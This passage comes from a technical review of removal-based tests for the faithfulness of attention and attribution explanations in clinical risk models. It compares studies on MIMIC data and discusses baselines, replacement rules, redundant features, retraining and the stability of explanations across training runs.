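Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of removal steps, five in their case, and $r_k$ contains all the features removed by step $k$. At $k=0$ nothing has been removed, so the first term is zero. Replacing $x \setminus r_k$ with $r_k$ gives the formula for sufficiency.

Suppose the example patient's risk falls from 0.80 to 0.62 without the top feature, to 0.35 without the top three and to 0.30 without the top five. The falls from the original risk are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.50, so the AOPC is (0 + 0.18 + 0.45 + 0.50) / 4, or about 0.28. If a second explanation picks the same five features but ranks the weakest first, the falls might be 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, for an AOPC of about 0.16. Both explanations end at a risk of 0.30, but the first has a higher AOPC because it ranks the important features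 earlier.

### Why the random baseline matters

Deleting any words from a text damages it, and this can contribute to a removal score. DeYoung and colleagues compared raw attention, gradients and LIME with a baseline that gave words random scores, averaged over ten runs. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. On film reviews, the AOPC for comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores, so the random baseline reached nearly half of attention's score. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037 and the random baseline 0.034, so attention's highlights were barely more informative than chance.

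The dataset closest to medicine consists of articles about randomised controlled trials, in which doctors had marked the passages that support each conclusion. Attention matched the doctors' markings far better than the other methods did, with an AUPRC of 0.506, compared with 0.016 for gradients and 0.014 for both LIME and random scores. Yet removing the words that attention ranked highest barely changed the model's confidence, so the model apparently did not depend on them. The drop in confidence (comprehensiveness) was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random scores and 0.046 for gradients.

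The model's poor performance, with an F1 score of 0.429, weakens that example. DeYoung and colleagues note that models with poor results tend to show only small differences between any of the rankings. Such models may have learned little that an explanation could identify.

### From one patient to an average

The example patient's difference of 0.41 could be due to chance. To test the model across patients, the experimenter takes the fall from removing highlighted features, subtracts the fall from removing random ones, and averages this difference over all test patients. Suppose that over 1,000 patients the average difference is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{1000}$, about 0.008, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.105 to 0.135. The interval is well above zero, so removing highlighted features causes a larger fall on average than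 removing random ones.

With a mean difference of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.25, random features would do better than the highlighted ones for roughly a third of patients, if the differences follow a bell curve. A narrow confidence interval means the average difference is known precisely, but it doesn't guarantee that the highlighted features will do better for the next patient.

Differences in probability are often far from bell-shaped, so many researchers use the bootstrap instead of the formula. They draw 1,000 patients at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recompute the average. They repeat this a few thousand times and use the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. When comparing two explanation methods, they should subtract one method's score from the other's for each patient before averaging, because both methods are tested on the same patients and a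 patient whose prediction is easy to disturb will raise both scores.

Such an interval accounts only for chance differences in which patients ended up in the test set, not for how the result might change if the developers trained the model again.

### Scores from different models

The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could reach depend on how the model works, as *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates with simple toy models. An AOPC of 0.28 on one model is therefore not necessarily better than an AOPC of 0.16 on another.

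Two hypothetical models use only lactate and blood pressure. The first gives a risk of 0.9 if both are abnormal and 0.1 otherwise. The second gives 0.9 if either is abnormal and 0.1 otherwise. For a patient with both abnormalities, removing one feature lowers the first model's risk by 0.8, and removing the other as well changes nothing more. The second model's risk falls by 0.8 only when both features are removed. Averaged over removing one feature and removing both, the fall is 0.8 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, although "lactate and blood pressure" is a correct explanation for both.

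*Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model, which makes scores comparable across models but takes a lot of computing. Comparing several explanation methods on one model doesn't need this correction, because the limits are the same for every method.

An earlier medical study, *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022), had the same problem. Its model, ProtoPatient, predicts diagnoses from admission notes and has a separate set of attention weights for each diagnosis. Van Aken and colleagues masked the highlighted words step by step for sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia and measured how steeply performance dropped. It dropped most steeply with ProtoPatient's own highlights, which they took as proof that these were more faithful than the highlights from LIME and three other methods. But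 they had applied those four methods to another model, PubMedBERT, so the steeper drop could mean either that ProtoPatient's highlights were better or that ProtoPatient copes less well with missing words. To tell which, they would have needed to run all the methods on the same model or compare each model's results with its own random baseline.

### Gradient-weighted attention on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing methods only within the same model and task. They trained three models on each of three MIMIC-IV tasks: predicting death, diabetic ketoacidosis and length of stay. This gave nine model-task pairs. StageNet is a recurrent network without attention, StageAttn is the same network with an attention layer, and the third model is a transformer. They tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on about 1,000 random cases, because SHAP and LIME were too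 slow to run on every case.

They combined the two ERASER scores into one, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The example patient would get 0.45 × 0.94, or 0.42. For each pair they then counted which method scored higher:

| Method | Beat the random baseline | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
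| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention has only six pairs because it can't be applied to StageNet, which has no attention mechanism. DeepLIFT is a faster method related to integrated gradients, and GIM is a gradient method designed for large language models.

LIME scored worse than random highlighting in three of nine pairs. DeepLIFT also scored worse than random in three pairs, all involving models with attention. LIME's result is surprising because it had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets in ERASER. Fan and colleagues gave it 200 altered copies per patient, which may be too few for records with so many measurements. Even so, a method that works well on film reviews may not work well on intensive-care data.

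The result for gradient-weighted attention is encouraging, but winning 4 of 6 comparisons is weak evidence that it beats integrated gradients. If the two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least four about a third of the time. The count also treats a narrow win the same as a large one. It is safer to conclude that gradient-weighted attention was about as faithful as integrated gradients on these models, and it was about fifteen times faster. It failed most clearly on the transformer for length of stay, which was right only 24% of the time, while the other two models reached 58% and 59%. Tests of explanations are hard to interpret when the model is badly trained, as with ERASER's weak models.

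This test might also favour gradient-weighted attention. The method drops evidence against the chosen output, so its top-ranked features should all support the prediction. Ranking such features first raises the comprehensiveness score, which does not show that the opposing evidence was left out.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly", and they suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret. That qualification is essential because they tested only gradient-weighted attention scores, not raw attention weights. Their study therefore doesn't support displaying the raw weights as explanations, as Chen and colleagues did for heart failure.

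Adding attention may also make some predictions worse. StageAttn predicted death about as well as StageNet. For ketoacidosis, the two models had similar AUROC and AUPRC, but StageAttn's F1 score was 0.06, compared with 0.17 for StageNet.

### Raw attention on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested raw attention in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They used more than 130 variables from the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. Each feature was a single event, such as one lactate result. To remove an event, they replaced its value with the patient's value for the same variable at the nearest other time.

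They report attention scores for four models. The first is a transformer that sorts every measured value into a bin. The second has the same design, but they first trained it to forecast the next two hours of measurements. STraTS is a transformer that takes in the measured numbers directly, and HyMaTE combines a transformer with Mamba, a newer kind of sequence network. The table gives the AOPC for comprehensiveness, averaged over the three tasks and two datasets, with standard deviations from 2,000 bootstrap rounds:

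| Model | Raw attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | .053 ± .002 | .060 ± .003 | .002 ± .001 |
| Same design, pretrained | .019 ± .002 | .051 ± .002 | .003 ± .000 |
| HyMaTE | .051 ± .003 | .049 ± .003 | .002 ± .001 |
| STraTS | .016 ± .001 | .067 ± .003 | .007 ± .001 |

Raw attention did better than random selection on all four models, so the weights carry some information about what influenced the predictions. On HyMaTE, it did about as well as integrated gradients, with a gap of .002 that is smaller than the uncertainty. On the binned transformer, it was slightly worse, by .007, about twice the uncertainty in the difference. On the other two models, it was much worse. With STraTS, removing the events that attention ranked highest had only about twice the effect of removing random ones, while removing those that integrated gradients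 ranked highest had about four times the effect of removing attention's.

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, whose models share an architecture but differ in their training. After pretraining, the score for integrated gradients fell slightly, from .060 to .051, while the score for attention fell from .053 to .019. *Normalized AOPC* warns about comparing scores across models, but even allowing for that, attention went from nearly matching integrated gradients to scoring just over a third as high. Evidently, a developer can't tell whether a model's attention weights are worth displaying just from knowing that it is a transformer.

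These results may somewhat understate how well integrated gradients works. Yeo and colleagues ranked events by the size of their attribution scores and ignored the sign, so some of the top events probably counted against the prediction. Removing those events would reduce the measured fall.

### What the averages conceal

The average drop over removal steps (AOPC) can hide a change in which method does better. When Yeo and colleagues predicted death on MIMIC-III with the binned transformer, removing the top 10% of events lowered the predicted probability by 0.045 with events ranked by attention and by 0.057 with integrated gradients. At 30%, attention had the larger drop, 0.131 against 0.101, and it also had the higher AOPC, 0.100 against 0.086. The 10% result is probably more relevant to a bedside screen, which would show only a handful of events, though even 10% is far more events than anyone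 would display.

For the pretrained transformer on the same task, the attention ranking beat chance on comprehensiveness but did much worse than chance on sufficiency. Keeping only the 10% of events with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.250, compared with 0.051 for a random 10%. This may be because random events are spread over the whole stay and many variables, so they preserve a rough outline of the patient's condition, while the events with the most attention may be a cluster of similar ones. Integrated gradients also did worse than chance on sufficiency for the transformer without pretraining, where keeping the top 10% lowered the probability by 0.164, compared with 0.056 for a random 10%.

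So a method can find events that matter without finding enough of them to reproduce the prediction. In these cases, it is more accurate to read a heatmap as showing some of the events the model used than as showing everything it needed.

Raw attention, the simpler method, clearly held up better than integrated gradients in one test. Yeo and colleagues trained a binned transformer to predict death on MIMIC-III, then applied it without retraining to later patients from MIMIC-IV. On a sample of 500, the AOPC for attention hardly changed, from .100 to .097, while the AOPC for integrated gradients dropped from .086 to .045. Both datasets come from the same hospital, so this is a test over time and not across hospitals, and it covers only one model.

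Yeo and colleagues' own method, which describes a model's internal activity as a set of clinical concepts, scored highest on four of the five models in the study. It scored .086 on the binned transformer. However, part of its training rewards it for selecting concepts whose removal weakens the prediction. This resembles the removal test, so we would expect the method to have some advantage over methods without such training.

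### How the two studies fit together

Fan and colleagues found corrected attention about as faithful as integrated gradients. Yeo and colleagues found raw attention about as faithful as integrated gradients on one of four models, slightly less faithful on another and far less faithful on the other two. Because both studies tested integrated gradients, it could be used to compare their results indirectly. If corrected attention reliably matches integrated gradients and raw attention does so only sometimes, the correction seems worth making.

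This conclusion is probably right. It fits how attention is calculated, since the gradient supplies the factor that the raw weight leaves out, and Fan and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Chefer and colleagues that the correction improves faithfulness. But comparing the two studies gives it only weak support, because they used different models and only the task of predicting death is much the same in both. Fan and colleagues' score also includes sufficiency, while the AOPC values in the table above measure only comprehensiveness, and some of Yeo and colleagues' rankings did worse than chance on sufficiency. The results also depend on how features are removed. When Yeo and colleagues deleted events outright instead of replacing their values, raw attention beat integrated gradients on three of the four models.

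Neither study ran the same removal tests on raw and gradient-weighted attention in the same clinical model. Doing so would take little compute, because both explanations use attention weights that the model has already computed, and it would show which works better for that model. For now, the evidence favours gradient-weighted attention as the default. A developer who prefers raw weights should run a removal test on the finished model, with a random baseline and integrated gradients for comparison, because good results on a similar model are a poor guide.

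### Testing the evidence that a language model cites

Removal tests also work for explanations that don't use attention. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Cedar, a system in which a large language model predicts outcomes for young people with diabetes and lists the chart values behind each prediction. They masked parts of 70 records of type 2 diabetes and 40 of type 1 and ran the model again. Their measures differ from ERASER's. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the average change in the prediction when the model is given only the cited values, so their score of 0.95 means an average change of 0.05. They define comprehensiveness as the share of cited values that moved the probability by at least 0.10 when masked one at a time, which was 0.08 for type 2 and 0.05 for type 1. The closest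 equivalent to ERASER's comprehensiveness comes from masking the ten most important citations together, which moved the prediction by 0.32, about five times the 0.065 for ten random values. The citations therefore influenced the predictions as a group, though few of them mattered much alone. The high sufficiency is weaker evidence, because a model given only the cited values still has most of its original input. Cedar cited about 29 values per patient with type 2 diabetes, and Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that deleting all of the citations would remove most of the input.

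## When does removing features give a misleading answer?

After removing lactate from a record, the experimenter has to either fill the gap or shorten the record, and that choice can decide which explanation method scores best.

### What replaces the removed value

Yeo and colleagues ran their removal tests under three rules. Deletion drops the event from the patient's sequence altogether. Median replacement keeps the event but gives it the variable's median value in the training data. Nearest-value replacement, which they used for their main results, copies the patient's own value of that variable from the closest other time. Each cell below gives the AOPC (the average fall in predicted probability) for raw attention, integrated gradients and random selection, in that order:

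| Model | Deletion | Population median | Patient's nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | .191 / .112 / .006 | .085 / .100 / .022 | .053 / .060 / .002 |
| Same design, pretrained | .068 / .061 / .005 | .033 / .086 / .014 | .019 / .051 / .003 |
| HyMaTE | .143 / .066 / .004 | .082 / .098 / .023 | .051 / .049 / .002 |
| STraTS | .038 / .095 / .009 | .019 / .106 / .025 | .016 / .067 / .007 |

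On the binned transformer, attention scores 70% higher than integrated gradients under deletion but lower under the other two removal rules. With median replacement, integrated gradients does better than attention on all four models, and attention does worse than random selection on STraTS.

Part of the reversal probably comes from how Yeo and colleagues set up integrated gradients. They compared each event with a baseline in which the variable had its median value, so a high score means that an unusual value moved the prediction. Replacing values with the median tests that same effect. Deleting an event also removes the fact that staff took a measurement, which the scores leave out. A zero baseline would have come closer to including that fact, but when Yeo and colleagues tried one, the median baseline performed better.

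Median replacement makes any patient look more typical, whichever events it replaces. This is probably why random selection scores .022 on the binned transformer with median replacement but only .002 with nearest-value replacement. Nearest-value replacement can change the input too little. If a patient's lactate readings are 6.1, 5.8 and 6.3, replacing the middle one with a neighbour barely changes the prediction, even if the model relies heavily on lactate. The test then measures only what one reading adds to the readings around it.

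A removed feature can also be replaced with a random value. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, compared two methods that score an observation by replacing it and recording the change in the output. One draws the replacement uniformly at random, and the other draws it from values that occur in the data. In a simulation where a spike in one feature determined the label, the second method located the spike better, with an AUPRC of 0.932 against 0.894. It had no such advantage on MIMIC-III. Removing the 50 observations that each method ranked highest lowered the mortality model's AUROC by 0.068 for the second method and by 0.095 for the first, although the 0.095 is uncertain (±0.042). A value from another patient's record is realistic on its own but may not fit this patient.

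Tonekaboni and colleagues' method, FIT, trains a separate model to generate plausible measurements from the patient's history. Removing the 50 observations with the highest FIT scores lowered AUROC by 0.133, the largest drop of any method on that task. But the test favored FIT, because the researchers removed each observation by carrying the previous measurement forward. This takes away what the new observation added to the history, which is much the same thing FIT's scores measure.

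### Impossible patients

A chemical equation links blood pH, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide pressure. A patient with a bicarbonate of 8 mmol/L and a carbon dioxide pressure of 20 mmHg has a pH of about 7.22, which is too acidic. If the experimenter replaces the pH with a normal 7.40 and leaves the other two values unchanged, the resulting record could not come from a real patient. The training data contained no such combination, so training did not constrain the model's output for it. The predicted risk may change just because the record is unrealistic, and the experimenter would then count that change as evidence that pH mattered.

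Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in image recognition. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen photographs altered this way.

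A random baseline partly corrects for this, because random removal also produces strange records. But the highlighted measurements are often extreme values that fit together, such as the three signs of acidosis, and changing some of them may produce a stranger record than changing a few unrelated normal values.

The best remedy is to use replacements that fit the patient and to repeat the test under at least one other rule, with a separate random baseline for each. A ranking of methods can be trusted if it holds under each rule. In Yeo and colleagues' results, integrated gradients clearly beats attention under all three rules on only one model, STraTS. On the other three models, whether it does so depends on the rule.

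### When a missing test is a signal

Because doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, a model can learn to treat a record without one as reassuring.

Suppose the sepsis model gives a risk of 0.60 when lactate is 6, 0.35 when lactate is a normal 1.2, and 0.25 when the record contains no lactate test. Deleting the test lowers the risk by 0.35, of which 0.25 comes from the high value and 0.10 from the doctor's decision to order the test. A clinician who reads "lactate: 0.35" would attribute the whole drop to the high value. The experimenter can separate the two effects by first replacing the value with a normal one, then deleting the test, and reporting the drop in risk at each step.

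Removing a feature before the software prepares the data can give the model different input from removing it afterwards. In the MIMIC-III benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, if the experimenter deletes an hour's only glucose result from the raw record, the software fills in a value and marks that hour as "not measured". If the experimenter instead edits the number in the prepared data, the marker still indicates that glucose was measured. A paper could describe either edit as "we removed glucose", so it needs to specify what the model received.

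Feature removal also can't remove the result of a medical test that nobody ordered. Yeo and colleagues limit every explanation to measurements that exist, because changing an empty cell has no effect on their models' predictions. But the absence of a troponin test may have lowered the model's estimate of heart risk. To find out, the experimenter would have to add a normal troponin result and see whether the predicted risk changes.

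### Features that duplicate each other

Creatinine and urea both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.7 if either is high and 0.2 otherwise, and a patient has high values of both. Replacing either value alone with a normal one leaves the risk at 0.7, because the other is still high. Replacing both lowers it to 0.2.

Removing one feature at a time would suggest that kidney function has no influence on this prediction, although it accounts for the whole difference between a risk of 0.7 and 0.2. An explanation that highlights only creatinine gets a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as an irrelevant feature, but its sufficiency of 0 is a perfect score because creatinine alone keeps the risk at 0.7. Shapley scores handle this case better, giving each feature 0.25. Such redundancy may also explain why few of the values Cedar cited for its diabetes predictions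 mattered alone, although they mattered together.

The remedy is to remove related features as a group:

1. Before looking at any results, sort the features into groups that carry similar information, such as creatinine, urea and urine output.
2. Replace every member of a group at once, at every time point, and record the fall in risk.
3. Compare it with the fall from removing the same number of measurements at random, since larger groups tend to cause larger falls.
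4. To study one member, remove it after removing the rest of its group. With urea already normal, replacing creatinine lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.2.

Groups of features can also follow clinical practice. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest scoring a standard set of blood tests together, and they point out that combined changes in heart rate and blood pressure can signal instability.

Grouping variables for removal takes judgement. Yeo and colleagues sorted 135 intensive-care variables into ten categories, mostly organ systems, and placed 24 of them in two categories each. Lactate, for instance, is both cardiovascular and metabolic. A model may also use a substitute that the experimenter didn't expect, such as a diuretic order that reveals failing kidneys. Testing every combination of variables would expose these substitutes, but 135 variables form 9,045 pairs and about 400,000 groups of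 three.

### Retraining after removal

The retrained networks in Hooker and colleagues' photograph experiment are an example of their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). Applied to patient records, it would work like this:

1. Compute importance scores for every patient in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10% of features in each record with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training records and measure its accuracy on the altered test records.
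4. Repeat with larger percentages and several training runs at each.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen features.

If the scores identify the important features, removing the highest-scoring ones should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random. Each new model has trained on altered records, so such records now resemble its training data.

On three image datasets, three commonly used methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random selection, although they had appeared to work in tests without retraining. Two methods that combine scores from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random.

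ROAR mostly measures what information the data contain, but a hospital usually wants to know what its own model uses. Suppose the hospital's model uses creatinine and ignores urea, and an explanation highlights creatinine. ROAR replaces creatinine in every record and trains a new model, which learns to use urea instead and is almost as accurate. The explanation then appears to have failed, although it correctly described the hospital's model.

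Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model and that redundant features can hide an effect. One of their own tests illustrates the difference between the two questions. They generated artificial records with 16 features. All 16 share a noise signal, but only four also contain the signal that determines the label. They treat a ranking that puts the other twelve first as the worst possible. Removing those twelve does not reduce accuracy if the model is retrained, but accuracy drops quickly if it is not. They present this drop as a fault of testing without retraining.

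But the model in this test can use the twelve features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four, so it may have depended on the twelve. Similarly, urine creatinine reveals little about kidney damage by itself, but doctors use it to correct a urine albumin result for how dilute the sample is. If the record also contains urine specific gravity, another measure of dilution, a retrained model could switch to that, and ROAR would wrongly indicate that urine creatinine was unimportant to the original model.

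Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) reduced the redundancy problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by recomputing the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining. Once creatinine is removed, the new model's explanation should highlight urea, which is then removed in the next round. They tested LSTM models with attention on the MIMIC diabetes and anaemia notes, which average more than 2,200 words. Their score is the area between the accuracy curves for random and ranked removal, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of zero means the ranking is no better than random.

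| Ranking | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 66.5% | 7.6% |
| Gradient | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.4% | 4.9% |

Attention did very well on diabetes, but on anaemia it was barely distinguishable from random, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 15.5%. The gradient ranking did well on diabetes only with the recomputed scores, so ordinary ROAR would not have shown this. However, Madsen and colleagues state that retraining evaluates a model architecture, not any specific trained model.

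Retraining can also let a model learn the correct label from which words were masked. The importance scores in these tests are calculated for the correct label, so they may mark "insulin" as important in the notes of patients with diabetes but not in other notes. Masking then removes the word mostly from the diabetic patients' notes, and a retrained model can learn that a note still containing "insulin" probably belongs to a patient without diabetes. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes another problem, a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, which spread importance smoothly over neighbouring pixels.

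ROAR is therefore more useful for deciding which tests a future model needs than for checking the explanations of a model already in use. To avoid unfamiliar records, a developer can instead hide random features throughout the original training. The model then learns to handle incomplete records, and the developer can run the removal test on the same model that the hospital will use.

### When the criteria disagree

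The creatinine highlight got the worst possible verdict from comprehensiveness and the best from sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts can occur between any two of three common criteria. The third is infidelity, which treats importance scores as forecasts of how much the output will change:

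$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance scores, $s$ is the model's output score and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$. The formula gives the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

Their example has four yes/no features, here called A to D, all present. The model's score is 20, and removing A, B, C or D alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Infidelity tests these single removals, while the other two criteria remove or keep each explanation's top two features:

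| Importance of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it does worst on sufficiency because A and B alone give a score of only 1. Removing C and D together lowers the score by 19 points, although removing either alone lowers it by at most 2. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't behaving oddly. The criteria disagree because each feature's effect depends on which others are present, and each criterion tests different combinations.

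Combining the criteria into one score hides the conflict between them. Dividing the scores by 20 converts them to probabilities, and Fan and colleagues' formula, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), then gives 0.035, 0.263 and 0.285 for the three explanations. The third explanation scores highest, even though the second is better on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more accurate measurement can't settle this. An explanation is faithful only if what it implies about the model is true, but a list of highlighted features could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They advise choosing the criterion according to the explanation's purpose and any rules that govern it, and reporting the choice with the reasons.

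The notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit are one example. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either one in the notice. The equal split is a reasonable way to share responsibility, but it is a poor guide for an applicant looking for errors to correct.

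The same reasoning applies in hospitals. A doctor who suspects that a mistyped potassium result set off an alarm needs to know what happens when that one value changes, so the right test is to change one feature at a time. If the doctor will see only five highlighted values, sufficiency matters more. But a developer can usually find a purpose that suits the most flattering score, so developers should choose the criterion before running the test and report the other scores as well.

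### Influence on the model and causes of disease

Even a perfect removal test measures only how the model responds to a changed record, not how the patient would respond to different treatment.

Vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, show how deleting a treatment from a patient's record differs from stopping it. Yeo and colleagues found that one of their models had learned a pattern combining vasopressors, high lactate and poor circulation, and the odds of death were 6.63 times as high among patients who showed it. Doctors give vasopressors to people who are already in danger, so the drug is a sign of high risk even when it helps. Deleting it from such a patient's record might well lower the predicted risk, and an explanation that highlighted the drug would then be faithful to the model, even though stopping the drug could kill the patient.

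Mechanical ventilation appeared in two of the model's patterns. It was associated with 4.85 times the odds of death when combined with respiratory failure, and 0.16 times the odds when combined with good oxygen levels and modest oxygen support. These figures describe the patients on ventilators, and a doctor can't use them to predict how a ventilator would affect another patient. A pattern for severe acidosis also included NPH insulin, an intermediate-acting type. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this may only reflect how often the two occur together in diabetic patients.

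Removing a feature that causes disease can also leave a model's prediction unchanged. Smoking damages the lungs, but a model that already has a patient's lung function and oxygen levels may give the same prediction with or without the smoking history. A removal test would correctly show that smoking history had no influence on the prediction, but a doctor would still be right to tell the patient to quit. To learn whether a treatment changes the outcome, researchers need a randomised trial, or an observational study that can separate the treatment's effect from doctors' reasons for giving it.

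## Do highlighted features stay the same when the model changes?

A removal test examines one trained model. Developers retrain models on newer records and replace them with better ones, so a clinician who has learned to expect a highlight on lactate may find it gone after an update. Researchers study this by comparing highlights across models, and their papers often run together three comparisons that answer different questions:

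| Comparison | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| One model, retrained from different random starting values | How stable the explanation is | Whether any one version's explanation is faithful |
| A model with and without its attention layer | Whether attention improves the predictions | Whether the attention weights explain them |
| Different models or explanation methods on the same patients | Whether a highlight survives a change of model or method | Which of two conflicting lists is right |

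The last row covers two experiments. If researchers apply SHAP to two models and get different lists of highlighted features, both lists may be right, because the models may work differently. If they apply SHAP and attention to the same model and the lists differ, either at least one list is wrong or the two methods measure different things. If both the model and the method change, researchers can't tell which change caused the disagreement.

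### Measuring the overlap

Suppose two training runs of the sepsis model rank six features for the same patient:

| Rank | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lactate | Lactate |
| 2 | Creatinine | Urea |
| 3 | Heart rate | Heart rate |
| 4 | Urea | Creatinine |
| 5 | Sodium | Sodium |
| 6 | Age | Age |

Top-$k$ agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the two lists have in common. For the top three it is 2/3. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of different features in the two lists together, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features, then (without ties)

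$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.77.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Two feature rankings can have a very high rank correlation even when the bedside screens show completely different features. If the top five of 100 ranked features swap places with the next five, the correlation is still above 0.998, but the two top-five lists have no features in common.

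Researchers have to compare top-$k$ agreement with chance. Two random lists of $k$ features out of $n$ share, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of their features, which is 0.5 for three out of six and 0.05 for five out of 100. The 2/3 in the example is therefore only slightly better than chance. But creatinine and urea both measure kidney function, and if the researcher counts them as one feature, the two runs agree completely on the top three.

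### A thousand versions of one model

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 variants of one attention-based LSTM, each from different random starting values. The inputs were clinical time series with many variables, and the two tasks were to predict death and to sort patients into severity groups. They then compared the variants' attention scores for the same patient.

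The scores varied significantly between versions of the model. When Yadav and Subbian inspected the weights visually, they found that the versions did not consistently give high weight to the same feature-time pairs, such as lactate at hour 30. They concluded that attention is unreliable as an interpretability tool for clinical decisions based on this kind of data.

The result comes from a thousand versions of the model, so a few unlucky runs can't explain it. But requiring versions to agree on feature-time pairs is a strict standard. Because the MIMIC-III benchmark carries old measurements forward, lactate at hour 30 and lactate at hour 31 are often the same number. If one version attends to hour 30 and another to hour 31, the weights differ, but a clinician would read both as "lactate". Adding up each variable's attention over the whole stay would show how much of the variation comes from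 these harmless differences in timing. It also matters whether the versions that disagree predict equally well, since a hospital wouldn't install the poor ones.

But good accuracy doesn't guarantee sensible attention. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) tested models that label a set of items as positive if it contains certain important items. The researchers picked the five configurations with the best validation accuracy, as a developer would, and trained each one 100 times. They then measured how well attention separated the important items from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some configurations scored close to 0.75 in every run. Others had a non-negligible number of runs near 0.5, so a developer who trained such a model once could get useless highlights and be unable to tell from its accuracy.

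Earlier seed experiments on the MIMIC diabetes notes, including *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), also found unstable attention. Attention is unstable in transformers too, but the degree depends heavily on how researchers create the different versions of the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) used DistilBERT, a small language model, and checked whether neighbouring words swapped places in the attention ranking. When the researchers added random noise to the parameters that compute attention, 88% of 59 word pairs swapped in more than a tenth of the versions. When they instead fine-tuned the model (continued its training on a specific task) with five different seeds, the figure was 14.5%. The fine-tuning result is closer to what a hospital would see after an update, but it probably understates the effect of training from scratch, because fine-tuning starts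 from the same pretrained network each time.

Developers may be able to reduce the instability through their training settings. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) retrained language models and found that the attention heads in the middle layers changed most between runs, and that deeper models were less stable. Weight decay, a common setting that discourages large parameters, made the heads considerably more stable. Such settings may not noticeably affect a model's performance, so a developer who looks only at accuracy may have no reason to choose the more stable one. The same setting may not work for clinical models, but it would be easy to try.

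### Could every version be right?

One objection to Yadav and Subbian is that equally accurate models may actually use different features. If the model from one training run bases its risk estimate on creatinine and the model from another uses urea, and each explanation highlights the feature its model uses, both explanations are faithful.

*The Attribution Impossibility* generalizes this by showing that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking has to put either creatinine or urea first. To be faithful as well, it has to put creatinine first for the first model and urea first for the second, which makes it unstable. The solution is to give up completeness and report the two as tied, or as a single item called "kidney function".

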